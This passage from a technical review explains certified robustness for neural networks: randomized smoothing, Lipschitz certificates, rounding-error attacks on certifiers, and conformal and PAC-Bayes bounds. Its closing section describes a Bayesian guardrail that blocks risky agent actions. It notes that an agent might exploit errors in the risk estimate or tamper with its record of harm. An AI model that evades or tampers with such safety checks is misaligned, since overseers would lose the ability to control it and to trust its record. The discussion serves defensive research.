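Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the classifier assigns a noisy copy to the winning class and to the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.32. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker limited to 0.32 could change one pixel by about 80 of the 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by about 8 each.

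The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies before and after the input moves. Moving the input by a distance $d$ moves its cloud by $d$ too, and if the two clouds largely overlap, the votes can't differ much. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is a flat plane at right angles to the move, and the winner's share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, the winner keeps at least 61% of the votes after a move of 0.25 and at least 50% after a move of 0.32.

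Averaging over weights gives no such guarantee. The posterior stays the same when the input changes, so nothing limits how fast the sampled networks' outputs can change, either separately or on average. The software could average over both weights and input noise, because the theorem also holds for a random classifier. It would draw new weights from a posterior for every noisy copy of the input, and the certificate would then cover the resulting vote.

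Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the software estimates a lower limit from a sample. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same class, a user who accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of error can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about $3.2\sigma$. More noise raises this maximum radius but hides details of the image, so accuracy falls.

### Four ways the two can come apart

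A prediction can be certified but wrong. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, smoothed ResNet-50, a standard image network, and certified 70.1% of its ImageNet predictions within a radius of 0.14. 56.1% of the images were both certified and correctly classified, so one certified prediction in five was wrong. A Bayesian neural network might flag some of these mistakes, but not mistakes that all its sampled networks make.

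A prediction can also be confident but fragile. The MNIST networks of Feng and colleagues classified over 99% of clean digits correctly, but fewer than 1% under a many-step attack. High confidence in a clean digit was justified, but a sound certifier would have certified almost none of these predictions for changes of that size.

A prediction can also be uncertain but stable. Suppose a network gives one of two diseases a probability of 55% on a blurred scan, which is a logit gap of 0.2, and no allowed change to the scan can move the gap by more than 0.1. The prediction gets a certificate, although it will be wrong almost half the time. Smoothing can hide this uncertainty because it counts only the top class on each noisy copy. If the network gives the same disease 55% on every copy, that disease gets all the votes.

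An unfamiliar input may lie far outside any certified range. Brightening every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range moves the image a distance of 5.5, while current certificates for such images rarely reach a radius of 2.5. The software can compute a new certificate around the brightened image, or around a house number shown to an animal classifier, but the house number's certificate would only prove that a meaningless answer is stable. Uncertainty estimates are better suited to unfamiliar inputs, but they carry no guarantee. Even the near-exact posterior of Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues gave a house number lower uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 image about one time in eight.

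Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether predictions that stay stable under six mild image changes, including small rotations, blur and compression, are more likely to be correct. On clean images, their stability score detected mistakes less well than softmax confidence. Among predictions with similar logit gaps, how far the logits moved predicted mistakes barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.515. Models trained on retinal scans made many stable mistakes, partly because class frequencies differed between the training and test data.

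Stability was more useful when an attacker had manipulated the confidence. After gradient attacks of up to 2/255 per pixel, the stability score separated attacked images from clean ones with an area of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but then changes the label much less often.

### How far certificates reach now

Smoothing works with very large networks because it only needs to run them. The version in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a diffusion model with 552 million weights to remove the added noise and a classifier with 305 million weights to label the result. The best noise level increases with the radius being certified, so the method chooses a level for each image. An attacker could try to influence this choice, so a second smoothed network makes it, and the certificate covers only the radius within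 which both the noise level and the class provably stay the same.

Other certificates use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the constant is 1 and the top logit leads all others by 0.5, no input change shorter than $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$ can alter the class. The usual upper bound for a whole network is the product of its layers' constants, so ten layers that can each double distances give a useless bound of 1,024. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances exactly. Its networks have up to 2 billion weights and need only one pass per certificate.

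The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images that each method both certified and classified correctly. The networks of Cohen and colleagues used the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | No change | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 57 to 67 | 49 | 37 | not given | 19 |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, noise 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
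| Sun and colleagues, noise 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, 2 billion weights | 41.0 | not given | 22.4 | not given | not given |

At radii up to 1.5, Sun and colleagues improved on an earlier method with several noise levels, but a single noise level of 0.5 did better still. It failed only at 2.0, which is beyond its limit of 1.6 ($3.2\sigma$). Smoothing does much better than the Lipschitz network at radius 1, but each certificate took 10,000 noisy copies of the input, or 100,000 in the 2019 work, and has a 0.1% chance of error. On one consumer graphics card, certifying a small CIFAR-10 image took 14 seconds with one noise level and 23 seconds with the two-stage method. For the smaller radius of 0.14, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network that correctly classified and certified 41.2% of ImageNet images.

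*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a certification method nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. The method calculates the effect of the smoothing noise with a locally linear approximation of the network. Such an approximation can miss sharp changes near the input, so the result is a proof only if the approximation error is also bounded.

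These radii are still small. An ImageNet image at the usual size has 150,528 colour values, so changing each one by a single brightness level moves the image a distance of 1.5. A certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't cover that change. Certificates for text also weaken quickly. In a test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified the correct topic for 84.7% of news items when an attacker could insert one token, but for only 14.5% with five tokens.

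When the limit on input changes applies to each pixel separately, researchers mostly use bound propagation or exact search to certify robustness. Exact search can take time that grows exponentially with network size. Training a network to be easy to certify lowers its ordinary accuracy. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) reduced this loss by training such networks to imitate the internal features of adversarially trained networks, which are more accurate but hard to certify.

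### Valid proofs and unsafe predictions

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.3 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0.3125. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether such errors could lead a formally verified certifier that used exact arithmetic to issue false certificates.

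For normally trained networks, Murray's search found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and none for ordinary test images at the standard radii. Murray then considered an attacker who controls the weights. The attacker adds a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancels it in the next layer. This hardly changes the outputs in exact arithmetic, but in practice it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, it refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

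A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead calculates the largest possible rounding error for all inputs within the radius, and requires the logit gap to exceed that error too. This removed few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment restored most of those lost.

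A certificate can also be correct without guaranteeing that predictions stay accurate under attack. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) studied networks that read brain signals and identify which movement a person is imagining. The certificate guaranteed that an input change of size $\epsilon$ would move the output by at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. This bound held for all nine people tested, yet an attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ reduced accuracy by 25.7%.

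Any valid Lipschitz constant $L$ guarantees that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ moves the output by at most $L\epsilon$, so passing a test of this bound doesn't show whether the predicted class stays the same. If $L$ is 40 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25, the output can move by 10, far more than a logit gap of 2. Bindra concludes that certificates should be used together with attack tests. Certifying the class itself would have required comparing $L\epsilon$ with the logit gap, and these predictions would have failed.

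### Why aircraft networks did better than image networks

In the aircraft study by Wicker, Patane and colleagues, networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had better robustness certificates than networks trained with variational inference. But in the image experiments by Feng and colleagues, networks sampled the same way lost almost all their accuracy under adversarial attack.

The number of inputs probably explains much of the difference. The aircraft networks receive only a handful of measurements, so the team could divide the whole input space into 1.8 million regions. Even splitting each pixel's range in two would give $2^{784}$ regions for an MNIST image. An attacker can also combine small changes to more inputs in an image. If a unit's weights are all 0.1 or −0.1, changing three inputs by 0.01 each can shift its total by 0.003, while changing 784 inputs by the same amount can shift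 it by 0.78. Feng and colleagues also allowed much larger changes to each pixel, up to 0.3.

The aircraft study compared certified bounds, while Feng and colleagues measured accuracy under attack. In the aircraft study, a higher bound doesn't prove that the sampled networks were more robust than the variational ones, because a finite list of networks is easier to certify. Feng and colleagues' sampler may have covered little of the posterior. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from them which difference matters most.

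### Guarantees that hold on average

Some methods, such as conformal prediction, guarantee a low rate of failure instead of ruling out failure for each input. Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker's inputs, because they aren't exchangeable with the held-out examples.

Conformal methods can be made to resist attacks by scoring each held-out example by its worst nearby version, but finding that version is a certification problem. Smoothing instead lets us calculate a stricter error target for clean data. Suppose mistakes occur on 2.7% of noisy copies of clean inputs, with noise of 0.5. By the overlap argument, they occur on at most 5% of noisy copies after an attacker moves each input by up to 0.14. Calibrating to 2.7% on clean data therefore gives a 5% guarantee under such an attack.

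Zargarbashi and colleagues use this idea to replace a certificate with a proxy that needs much less computation. They run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and choose a threshold that the model's confidence on noisy copies of uncertifiable images rarely exceeds. The proxy then accepts a new prediction if the model's confidence on a single noisy copy of the input exceeds the threshold. Averaged over future inputs, the chance that it accepts a prediction that an attack has changed is at most 5%.

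On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of predictions, compared with 70% for full smoothing. It reduced the number of passes from 2,000 to 51, 50 of which determine the label. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. But the 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if 56% are approved, up to 9% of the approvals could be false, and those could all fall in one rare class. At radius 0.75, the calibration target would be 0.08%, which 500 calibration images are too few to establish even if none of them fails. The basic version certified no predictions at that radius.

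The no-flip certificate of Kalita and Singh takes even less computation. On unlabelled images, they measure how far their six mild changes move the logits. A new prediction gets a certificate if nearly all of these movements are too small to overcome its logit gap. The chance that a prediction gets a certificate and still flips stayed within the chosen limit in all 84 runs. This limit applies only to the same six kinds of change, not to deliberate attacks.

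Certified calibration, proposed by Emde and colleagues in 2024, bounds how much an attack can damage a model's calibration. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) has the same goal for medical images. Its bound for each confidence bin is the sum of the calibration gap on clean images, an allowance for sampling error, and the largest expected change in confidence. For a bin with 200 images, a clean gap of 0.05, and a confidence that can change by 0.1 within the certified radius, the bound is about 0.25.

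The method doesn't prove its bound in the usual sense, because it estimates the change in confidence from the gradient at the original image, and the gradient may be steeper nearby. The sampling allowance also has to cover any loss of accuracy under attack, although an attack can change many labels at once. The bound held in 90% to 99% of bins with vision transformers on familiar data, but in only 23% to 57% with a smaller network on scans that differed from the training data.

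**Provable out-of-distribution detection.** For out-of-distribution inputs, a certificate limits how confident the network can be, rather than guaranteeing that its prediction stays the same. Wicker, Patane and colleagues reported such certificates for a digit-recognition network shown pictures of clothing, though their figures are doubtful. Each proof covers only the tested images and images close to them, so a new kind of out-of-distribution image needs its own proof.

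**PAC-Bayes bounds.** These limit the average error on new data of networks drawn from a distribution $q$, such as an approximate posterior. For errors between 0 and 1 and $n$ training examples, a common version states that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of training data,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}[\text{true error}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}[\text{training error}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

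With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 500 from the prior $p$, a training error of 2% and $\delta = 0.05$, the true error is at most about 18%. The bound holds for any prior chosen without using the training data, even an unrealistic one, though a poor prior makes it looser.

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) extends such bounds to attacked inputs. In a linear model, an attacker who can move the input by a distance $d$ can increase the size of an error by up to $d$ times the length of the weight vector. If the original error is 0.5, the weight vector has length 2 and $d$ is 0.1, the worst error is 0.7. Using this worst error in the loss gives a robust posterior, and the paper proves bounds on the posterior's average loss with and without an attack. The theorems assume that the labels come from a linear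 function with Gaussian noise, so they don't cover neural networks.

### Bounding an agent's probability of harm

Uncertainty about the right model also matters for AI systems that take actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper limit on the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the limit is too high. The posterior is over theories, each a complete probabilistic account of how observations arise.

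Averaging over theories can hide a danger that only one of them predicts. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and give an action a 1%, 2% and 60% chance of causing harm. The average is 4.2%, but if the third theory is true, the risk is 60%. The guardrail therefore uses the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha = 0.04$, it keeps all three theories and the upper limit on the risk is 60%, but with $\alpha = 0.1$, it drops the third and the limit falls to 2%.

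Bengio and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the limit is never below the true risk. The main step is showing that the true theory's posterior probability has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever dropping below $\delta$ times its prior. If it never does, it always stays above $\alpha$, so the guardrail keeps the true theory. This holds even if the agent's own actions affect what data it sees.

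The proof assumes that the true theory is on a countable list and has a prior probability above zero. A Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian prior doesn't meet this condition, because every exact setting of the weights has a prior probability of zero. The proof also requires the exact posterior and a definition of harm that the theories can make predictions about.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. The rule behind the rewards was equally likely to be any of 1,024 candidates, so a 95% guarantee required an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. With very small values of $\alpha$, the guardrail prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action. With values near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that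 averaged over the posterior.

The limit for each action also has to be very low if the agent acts many times. With a 10% risk per action, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%.

The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include computing the posterior for realistic theories and preventing an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate. The attacks on image networks show that the second problem is serious, since they could make approximate posteriors confident about wrong answers. An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. While the record is accurate, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail will probably keep both theories, so it can block a first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

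*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops a related guardrail for a system that makes predictions. It compares the risk of harm if the system gives a prediction with the risk if it abstains, and withholds the prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more. With a threshold of 1 in natural logs, the guardrail would withhold a prediction that raised the risk from 1% to 2.7%. People have to specify the harmful event, but they can do so in ordinary language, and the posterior can account for several interpretations of their words. They also have to set the threshold low enough to allow for errors in the estimated risk, including any that an agent could exploit.
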